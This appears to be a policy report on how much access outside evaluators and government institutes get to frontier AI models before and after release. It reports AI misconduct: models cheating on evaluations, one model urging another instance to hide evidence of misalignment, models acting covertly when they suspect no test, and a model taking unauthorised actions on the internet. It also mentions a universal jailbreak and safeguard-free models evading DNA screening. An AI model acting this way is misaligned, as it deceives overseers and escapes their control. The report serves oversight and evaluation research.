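Other checks on the same model remained incomplete. METR analysed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped to extend this analysis to all its main evaluations in future. It also could not finish a fully like-for-like comparison of the software tools a model uses to carry out tasks. METR did not blame the schedule for either gap, and neither changed its conclusion that the model posed low risk. But testers are likely to trim this kind of work first when time is short.

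More testing days would not always produce a clear answer. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard tools. METR (2026) put the time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust. Its tests could not reliably measure horizons as long as the higher estimate, and extra time with the model would not have changed that. METR would have needed longer or better-protected tasks, which it could have prepared before the testing window opened.

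A long testing window may still miss a model's final safeguards, because a developer may be changing them days before launch. The British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many different requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration. Transformer does not attribute this to a lack of time. To check a repair before launch, testers need time after it is made, even if they had a long window earlier.

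SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against biological misuse only after the model's limited release to trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* does not explain why this test came later than the others.

### Have the windows become shorter?

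The Financial Times made the best-known claim of a decline, reporting that OpenAI had cut the time for evaluations from weeks or months to "just a few days". An online reference page, *Lab Behavior & Industry*, restates this as a fall of more than 95%, from over six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for o3.

That percentage is unreliable. The published GPT-4 dates show when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, but nobody has stated how long any of them had the model. The figure for o3 comes from the Financial Times' sources, but METR worked on the model for three weeks. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI may have given some testers a few days and METR longer. But comparing the length of the whole programme in 2023 with the shortest time any one tester had in 2025 would show a steep fall even if no tester's time had been cut.

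The comparison is fairer when the tester and developer stay the same. METR's access to OpenAI's models grew from five working days for o1-preview in September 2024 to 20 for GPT-5 in August 2025. After testing o1-preview, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. After testing GPT-5, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that increased access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She meant access in general, so the extra days explain only part of the improvement.

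METR's next testing period with OpenAI was shorter, at about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and less than 20 days is easiest to justify for that kind of release. In its published summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists the model versions it received but gives no start date, so the series has no figure for 2026.

The British institute's testing periods for Anthropic's models show no such growth. It had at most five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Three periods within five months are too few to establish a decline, but all were far shorter than the EU standard, and the lowest figure is for the newest and presumably most capable model.

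The GPT-5.6 tests are the clearest sign of longer access in 2026. Four private red-team organisations started on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI called the period before general availability its "most extensive evaluation period yet". The testers had 17 working days before OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of trusted organisations, which is short of the 20-day standard. They had 26 before 9 July, when OpenAI published a system card describing the models as broadly available, which exceeds it. The June date is the relevant one for dangers that a trusted customer could cause or suffer, and the July date for misuse by the general public.

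These organisations were trying to break the model's safeguards and reported their findings to OpenAI so it could fix the weaknesses. They had also worked with OpenAI for a long time, so they did not have to start from scratch. An organisation measuring dangerous capabilities could have had much less time, so their month with the model is compatible with what testers told Axios a few weeks later.

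Missing figures make any overall trend doubtful. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists ten model reports produced with developers from March 2023 to the end of 2025. Chen found the length of only six of the evaluations. He has one entry for Google, from early 2024, and none for Meta or xAI, although METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access. The missing testing periods could be longer or shorter than those in the table, because developers may prefer to publish long ones while testers have more reason to mention short ones.

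The newest releases add little information about how long testers had access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes pre-release tests by SecureBio and the security company Irregular, but its sections on their work give results without dates of access. METR lists a partnership evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, but that date does not show when METR first received the model.

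The dates of the testing windows also fit poorly with the idea that security measures caused the shortest ones. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between September 2024 and August 2025, while OpenAI was introducing project compartments and tighter control of its internal systems. Anthropic gave the British institute three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before it began its second round of security hardening. But Anthropic's first round, in May 2025, came before all three of the institute's dated windows, so there is no earlier dated window to show whether that round shortened the institute's testing time.

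## Which versions of a model do private testers receive?

Since 2025 OpenAI has given some private testers versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests, and has let some read the raw chain of thought. As far as anyone has disclosed, private testers have mostly been unable to fine-tune models or access their internals before release.

### What a refusal hides

In 2026, SecureBio tested whether two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol would design genetic sequences that could get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. OpenAI had switched off the content filters that normally block hazardous biological queries. The launch candidate, which OpenAI described as representative of the model it would release, still refused outright. A version known as "railfree" got past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, using a known method that SecureBio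 considered inconvenient for a criminal.

The refusal therefore came from the model's training, not from a filter. If SecureBio had received only the launch candidate, it would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's underlying ability.

Testers can answer some questions without the unguarded version. The launch candidate scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before on three of its four tests of biological knowledge, and higher than every human expert on all four. Refusals matter more when the model has to do something that looks dangerous. In a protein-design exercise, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on the steps it attempted but refused to do the highest-level planning.

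SecureBio says that railfree models, which have no outside filters and show no learned refusals, are also called helpful-only models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines a helpful-only model as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. The equivalence is SecureBio's, but it is reasonable to accept it because the definitions agree on the main point and the railfree version's behaviour on the screening task fits both.

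OpenAI makes helpful-only models through additional training, so they may differ from the launch candidate in more than their refusals, and a careful tester would want access to both.

### METR's access from GPT-4 to GPT-5

METR has published evaluations with developers since March 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and reported on GPT-4 and Claude. METR lists each evaluation as either a partnership or work done without the company's involvement. A partnership doesn't necessarily include access to the model before release. METR lists its GPT-4o report as a partnership, but published it in August 2024, twelve weeks after the model's release.

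For the OpenAI models from GPT-4 to o3, it is easier to establish when METR reported than what access it received. OpenAI states that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, but this describes its testers as a group. The statement doesn't show whether METR had the final version of GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-4.5 or o3, whether it had any of them without safeguards, or what it received in fine-tuning access, internals or technical background. Access to raw chain of thought became an important question only in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

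The evidence is better for GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had cut from its public report on the model. The cuts included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, so METR had evidently seen that reasoning. They also included details of an "assurance checklist". Charnock and colleagues describe one assurance METR received in 2025, when OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Such an assurance lets a tester know if its results are badly out of line and requires the developer to reveal almost nothing, but the tester has to take the developer's word for it.

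Other GPT-5 testers received different kinds of access. According to OpenAI, organisations testing for biological and cyber risks used the model with and without safety mitigations. "Several other organizations" could see the chain of thought directly, which helped them look for scheming and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice.

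Read literally, OpenAI's account means that the unguarded model and the raw reasoning went to different groups. A biology tester may have had a model that answered everything but no way to see why it failed at a task. A tester looking for scheming may have seen the reasoning, but only from a model that still refused some requests. Testers with both kinds of access could have answered more questions than those with only one.

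By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are public or ready for release. It provides deeper access when it judges that an evaluation requires such access.

Three months later, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had access to the final checkpoint, some of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. METR concluded that there had been no risk-critical changes in architecture or training incentives since GPT-5. It could not have established this by prompting the model, so this part of the assessment depended on what OpenAI told METR.

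### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol is the fullest that any private tester has itemised. METR received the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores, incidents from its internal use of the model, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running the model on coding tasks. METR does not mention fine-tuning or access to the model's internals.

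The background information strongly influenced METR's conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's own measurement of its abilities was unreliable, so METR relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond others.

OpenAI's incident reports included cases where the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. But if later models misbehaved less, METR would worry that they had merely learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to check for this in a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Giving testers a version without guardrails and its raw reasoning does not provide that access.

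Three months later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days through an API. It focused on whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not try to assess the model's alignment. One of its five tasks was a budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A model with its safeguards on is unlikely to refuse this task, so METR had less need for a helpful-only version than SecureBio did for DNA screening.

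Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes using a helpful-only variant of the model in the company's own test of covert influence campaigns. This does not establish whether METR or Frontier Design, the two outside evaluators that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names, received that variant.

Anthropic was more open with background information in 2026. It gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which was dated six days after the model's release. From August to October, METR worked at Anthropic on a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and had data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Both projects gave METR information that few outsiders had seen, but neither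 tested a model before release.

### Google's testers

Critics complained in 2024 that Google had given outside testers only safety-trained versions of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro and had not let them fine-tune the models. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro describes black-box access to a checkpoint from February 2024, through a chat interface and an API. Testers could turn the safety filters down or off.

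SecureBio's later result with GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the critics' point, because the model still refused requests after its filters were removed. Google's tests were still substantive, since the groups designed their own methods and some worked on the testing full time.

Little is public about what Google has allowed since. METR's list of evaluations contains no Gemini model. Apollo Research writes in a footnote to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that it has worked with "all frontier AI labs" on tests before release, presumably including Google, but it does not specify which versions each lab provided. Charnock and colleagues note that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has offered some control over how a model picks its next word. That can make measurements more precise, but it doesn't get around a refusal. Google may have gone well beyond its 2024 practice with some testers,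 but no published case shows this.

### What fine-tuning would add

A tester who receives a helpful-only version depends on the developer to have removed the refusals properly. Testers with fine-tuning access can instead train the model on examples of compliance themselves and see how easily its refusals disappear, which indicates what an attacker could do with stolen weights. This test also matters for models that customers can fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which Microsoft's cloud service let customers fine-tune.

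Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking problems when prompted. A tester trains it briefly on solutions to different problems, and it solves 40% of the original set. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught it that much, so the model probably had most of the ability already and the first score was too low. This isn't certain, because even brief training can teach a model something new.

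To estimate what a malicious user could achieve with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI invited outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks, but not to run the experiments. It changed its final procedure in response to their comments.

OpenAI gave a plausible explanation: the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise uncommon outside the major labs. Protecting the weights would have been a weak reason, since OpenAI was about to publish them. Reviewers can find mistakes in a method and recommend changes, but the developer still runs the experiments. If its staff are less skilled or persistent than a determined attacker, the estimate will be too low.

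### Apollo's case for white-box access

Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning help testers get past a model's refusals. Apollo is more concerned about models that notice they are being tested and behave better as a result. In a May 2026 post written with the organisation AVERI, it argued that outside testers need white-box access to deal with this.

The best evidence that such awareness changes behaviour comes from a joint project by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it acted covertly. Covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages that described the situation as a possible test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. By the first comparison, the ordinary test had found only a little over half as much covert action as occurred without those passages.

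Testers who can read the chain of thought will catch a model that writes that it suspects a test, but a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research cites a study in which Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations of its Mythos Preview model, the internal values the model computes as it produces an answer. Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Anthropic also reported a rate of 16% using a technique that turns internal states into readable text, but because the techniques differ, the higher rate isn't evidence that awareness had increased.

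Apollo could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was less aware of being tested or had become harder to read. Access to the model's activations might have helped.

In its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the models' internal signals associated with being tested, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo wants outside testers to be able to use the same technique, known as steering.

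It asks for five things as a minimum:

- the raw chain of thought
- fine-tuning
- versions with reduced safeguards
- all relevant tools
- activations

It also recommends giving outside evaluators the equivalent of any form of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo's evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment is strong evidence that testers should be able to edit a model's reasoning. That goes beyond standard black-box access, but a developer could probably offer it through an API without revealing activations. The Mythos Preview figures support access to activations more directly, but they come from Anthropic's own tools. They also measure awareness of being tested rather than misbehaviour, and a model that recognises a test might still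 behave as it would elsewhere.

Apollo also argues that training can hide a bad motive from a model's outputs more easily than from its activations. This is plausible, but Apollo offers no measurement of the difference. Apollo specializes in detecting deception, so it would benefit professionally from the access it recommends, but it also has more reason than most to know where current access falls short.

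Parity is the most practical of Apollo's proposals, because a developer that already steers a model internally has built the tool and still has to let outsiders use it safely. Apollo suggests isolated test environments for this but leaves the technical details to future research.

### The three access levels

Apollo uses "white-box" loosely. Of the things it requests under that name, only changing the model's internals, as in steering, clearly requires white-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Some testers already receive others, such as the raw chain of thought.

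Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each covering access to the model, information and time. They consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the tests.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics covered in training; the model's standing instructions and tools; developer's assertions about its own tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
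| AL2 | AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning, control over word choice, word probabilities, filter responses | AL1, plus technical settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2, plus viewing and changing all internals, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to filters | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

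They match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. On their reading, signatories should provide at least AL1. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and a developer could dispute the match.

| Case | Documented access | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o3, METR | Early checkpoints, by OpenAI's general account | Too little detail to place |
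| Gemini 1.5 Pro, outside groups | One checkpoint; filters off, but safety training in place | Below AL1 |
| GPT-5, biology and cyber testers | Early checkpoints, with and without mitigations | Part of AL1 |
| GPT-5, METR | Model's reasoning; assurances from OpenAI; 20 working days of access | Part of AL1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo | Two checkpoints; eight working days at most | Below AL1 on time |
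| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw chain of thought, substantial background | Most of AL1's model access; time unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio | Several checkpoints, railfree version, filters off | Most of AL1's model access; time unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR | API access for 10 business days | Below AL1 on time; versions unclear |

None of these cases documents everything in AL1, the level Charnock and colleagues regard as the minimum. Some testers may have received more than they or the developer disclosed.

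None of them documents the fine-tuning that AL2 requires, either. Charnock and colleagues still call AL2 the state of the art, because companies have provided its main ingredients at one time or another. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning on custom data and word probabilities. This is good evidence that each ingredient is feasible, but not that any private tester had them all for one unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. They expect that existing safeguards, such as API access and non-disclosure agreements, can reduce any that remain.

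Private testers have most clearly gained access to models without safeguards and to raw reasoning. Google's testers could turn off only the filters in 2024, some of OpenAI's testers had models without mitigations in 2025, and METR had both a version without guardrails and the raw chain of thought in 2026. But these examples involve different companies and testers, and METR's access before GPT-5 is too poorly documented to show exactly what it gained from OpenAI. Testers, especially METR, also received more background information.

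In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access (access to a model's internals) on a closed model. In May, Apollo was still asking for such access.

OpenAI gave testers a railfree (unguarded) version of GPT-5.6 Sol before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A railfree model is the easiest version to misuse, so fear of misuse had evidently not stopped OpenAI from sharing unguarded versions by then. But because testers received the model before the attack, this case is not evidence about the effect of the stricter containment that followed.

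The need to protect weights explains well why testers can't see a model's internals. It explains less well why they can't fine-tune the model, since a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without releasing the weights. Unfiltered fine-tuning could lead to misuse if a tester's training data or methods for defeating safeguards leaked, but OpenAI has shared helpful-only versions, which carry much the same risk.

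## What access do government institutes receive?

Government institutes in Britain and the United States receive unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed, much like the private testers with the most access. The British institute asked for this access in 2024 and has since received much of it. Neither institute has a legal right to it, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute.

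### Promises and delivery, 2023 to 2024

Around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies promised the British government access to new models before release, though accounts differ on who promised what. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* adds Amazon and Meta, but describes a looser agreement on voluntary safety testing.

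Few of the companies appeared to have provided the access they had promised by the spring of 2024. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute a model before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute any time to test it, and the company's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

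In 2024 the AI Security Institute gave a more positive account than Politico's, stating that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are compatible, since the one model could have come from a single cooperative company. But the institute may also have had access to unreleased models that it could not mention.

Companies' objections at the time were mostly practical. Meta's Nick Clegg did not want a separate procedure in every country. According to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily, people close to the companies urged the institute to work faster and noted that its findings could not legally force anyone to delay a release. These complaints were about cost and release schedules, not fear of theft or misuse.

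In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the American institute access to new models before and after public release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. Britain and the United States had agreed that April to work together on testing, and later in the year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing partly addressed Clegg's objection, because a developer could deal with two governments at once.

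The British institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Some were already on the market, so the total overstates how many it tested before release. Still, the institute had gone from one known pre-release test to several within a year.

### What the British institute asked for

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published after about a year of testing, gives the clearest statement of what a government tester needs. The institute wanted a helpful-only version of the model alongside the version due for release, safeguards it could switch on and off, and fine-tuning access through an API. It also wanted regular discussions with the developer's staff and the results of the developer's own tests, so it could calibrate its findings.

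This model access combines much of AL1 with the fine-tuning in AL2, on the scale that Charnock and colleagues later proposed. It doesn't include access to a model's internals, so protecting the model's weights would be a poor reason to refuse it.

One of the institute's requests, a guarantee that developers would not log its queries, does conflict with containment, because developers would use those logs to notice someone misusing a model that has no safeguards. The institute wanted the guarantee because a developer that sees the test questions can learn the method and prepare its next model for it. As a compromise, a developer could record how much the institute uses a model without keeping the text, though it would then see less of any misuse.

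The institute also asked for enough time for testing. It estimated that its lightest level of testing would take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and its deepest would take several weeks. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than even the lightest level requires.

In return, the institute offered its own security measures. It gave each company and each pre-release test a code name, restricted information to named groups of staff, and had specialists try to break into its systems. These measures should reassure a developer worried about leaks, and few small private testers could afford them.

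### Access to Mythos and Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to about 50 organisations because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its own assessment of the model the following week, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

In May the institute reported on a newer checkpoint, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a network in six of ten attempts. The first version had succeeded in three of ten. If the institute had received only the first version, it would have underestimated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had a month later.

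The institute also seems to have had plenty of capacity for these tests. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the main comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, but some experiments used up to 100 million. Testers on a shared, rate-limited connection could not easily use that many.

A test of Mythos 5 that the institute reported in August had even looser conditions. Anthropic later explained that the test deliberately ran without the model's safeguards and with internet access, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test. Anthropic's new rules for outside cyber testers, also published in August, make isolation from the internet the default.

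According to The Next Web, OpenAI gave the institute access to GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September and switched off the model's cyber classifiers for testing. This meets the request for safeguards that can be turned off, at least for cyber attacks. But the institute may not have had a helpful-only version, because the model's trained refusals may have remained.

Of the kinds of access requested, fine-tuning has the least evidence of being granted. The accounts of the Mythos and Astra tests describe removed safeguards but do not mention further training by the institute. If that is the full extent of its access, the institute is in much the same position as the private testers.

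### The American agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before and after release, and joint research. The centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta is not among these five companies.

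NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. Experts from across the government can take part. The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", where evaluators could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or enemy hackers. Private testers would find this hard to offer. However, the agreements do not show that any classified testing has taken place.

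The British arrangements are less clear. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give models to both institutes. But the only British agreement it describes is Microsoft's, which covers research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the effects of conversational AI on users. NIST's announcement covers only the American centre, so it is weak evidence that xAI promised anything to Britain.

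### What the public learns from government tests

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings, including its work on Mythos, and developers include others in their system cards. The institute said in its first-year review that it could not make all its results public and that its tests never certify a model as safe. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

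The American centre has become much more secretive, and government access does little for public scrutiny if the results stay inside the government. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer reported. Transformer also found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American one. Readers cannot tell whether the American testers found problems that the companies left out.

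### Europe's legal power and late access

Unlike the two institutes, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to check compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

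Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and has announced that it will request access when necessary. Clubic attributes the power to Article 55, but that article covers developers' own duties, such as testing their models.

The Commission may be unable to demand access to a model that a developer has not released in the EU, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. Pre-release access, which developers give the British institute voluntarily, is therefore the hardest kind to obtain under the Act.

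The EU has gained access through negotiation. In April 2026, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had no access for testing. After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September.

Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay in EU access to months of argument over its type and scope, and to US restrictions on foreign use of the model. The US government imposed the restrictions in June after officials found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report.

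Clubic's description of ENISA's access as one of the first practical uses of the AI Act seems doubtful. The talks began more than two months before the Commission could enforce the rules, and the Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The prospect of enforcement may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

| Model | British institute | ENISA |
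|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Published its assessment within about a week of the announcement | No access |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Reported tests in August, without safeguards | Access from September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Tested before release | Access about a week after release |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |

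Astra is the fairest comparison between the British institute and the Commission, because OpenAI released it after the Commission's powers took effect. The institute still got the model first, probably in part because it had almost three years of testing experience and established relationships with the labs.

None of this is a documented refusal of a European request. In April Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview as a containment measure against misuse, but it made an exception for the British institute and not for Germany's agency. From June the American restrictions were an obstacle that Anthropic could not remove on its own.

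### Britain loses access and regains it

The British institute's advantage was not secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that the institute had not tested the model before release, although comparable American bodies had access. The newspaper called this the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. If Politico's 2024 report was right, Claude 3 was an earlier case, though the institute was then only a few months old.

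Anthropic did not explain the decision. Some British officials suspected that Washington had requested it, but according to Minval Politika, this is unconfirmed. The institute's August test, in which Mythos 5 acted without permission on the internet, might also have made Anthropic cautious, but that would not explain why the company excluded every organisation outside the United States. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had told it no foreign organisation had the model, so other countries' institutes must have lacked access too.

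British testers could still examine Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model but has stricter protections for cybersecurity and biology. Those protections would hide much of what government testers most need to measure.

Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

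This reason concerns containment. A model that finds software flaws could help attackers, so the government wants time to repair its own systems. That is a weak reason for excluding the British institute, whose tests would add little to the risk. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had already launched on 22 September. If the request covered those models, their launch had already created a greater risk of misuse than a British test would.

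A senior American official gave Politico another reason, "because they're American companies", and said that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. That reason sounds more like a claim to priority than a security argument. The statement that the policy covers every new model is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Astra before its release only weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it.

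A rule that gives the American centre priority could also delay testing, because the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more capacity overall.

The restriction did not last. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of the American policy. Narayan did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

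At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could help governments that lack their own testers, but Britain cannot pass on access to American companies' models.

### Have private testers lost out to governments?

Security concerns have probably led developers and governments to work more closely together. The American centre says it needs its access to unguarded models to assess national security risks, and the 2026 agreements extended its work to three more companies. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argued that such testing depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft made this argument while announcing its agreements, so it shows how the company justified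 them, but the company may also have had other motives, such as good relations with Washington.

There is little sign that government access has reduced private testers' access. METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails in 2026, after the new American agreements, and SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra before its release, as the British institute did. Governments and private testers gained access to models without guardrails over much the same period. The two groups could still compete for a developer's staff and computing capacity, but there is no known case of a private tester losing time or access to a government institute.

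In September 2026, a tester's nationality mattered more than whether it was part of a government. METR, a private American organisation, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, while the White House was asking Anthropic to keep new models from an allied government's testers. In that case, security concerns shifted access towards the United States.

If developers came to treat classified testing as the main check on dangerous capabilities, private testers without security clearance could not take part or read the results.

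## Can outsiders examine models used only inside the labs?

Before 2025, outsiders had almost no way to examine models that developers used only internally, but a few now can. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at four developers, and that autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic gave METR nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI offered four organisations narrower access, which critics say falls short of a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

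### Why a test before release can come too late

Most outside testing follows the pattern of product safety. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it because the main danger is to its users. In January 2025 METR argued that this approach suits AI only if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. A powerful model can also endanger the public before it leaves the company. Outsiders could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while doing the company's work, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to other computers.

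In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model in early March and is using it to write code for the company by the middle of the month. Outside testers get access on 1 June, and the developer releases the model four weeks later. The testers get the EU Code's 20 business days, but the company had already been using the model for eleven weeks before they saw it.

OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because of safety concerns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testing that begins only at release would miss such a model, even if the company kept using it.

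METR also noted that some of these risks are easier to undo than others. Taking a model off the API stops customers from misusing it, and telling staff to stop using it ends the dangers of internal use. But as long as the company keeps the weights, someone can steal them. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considered testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

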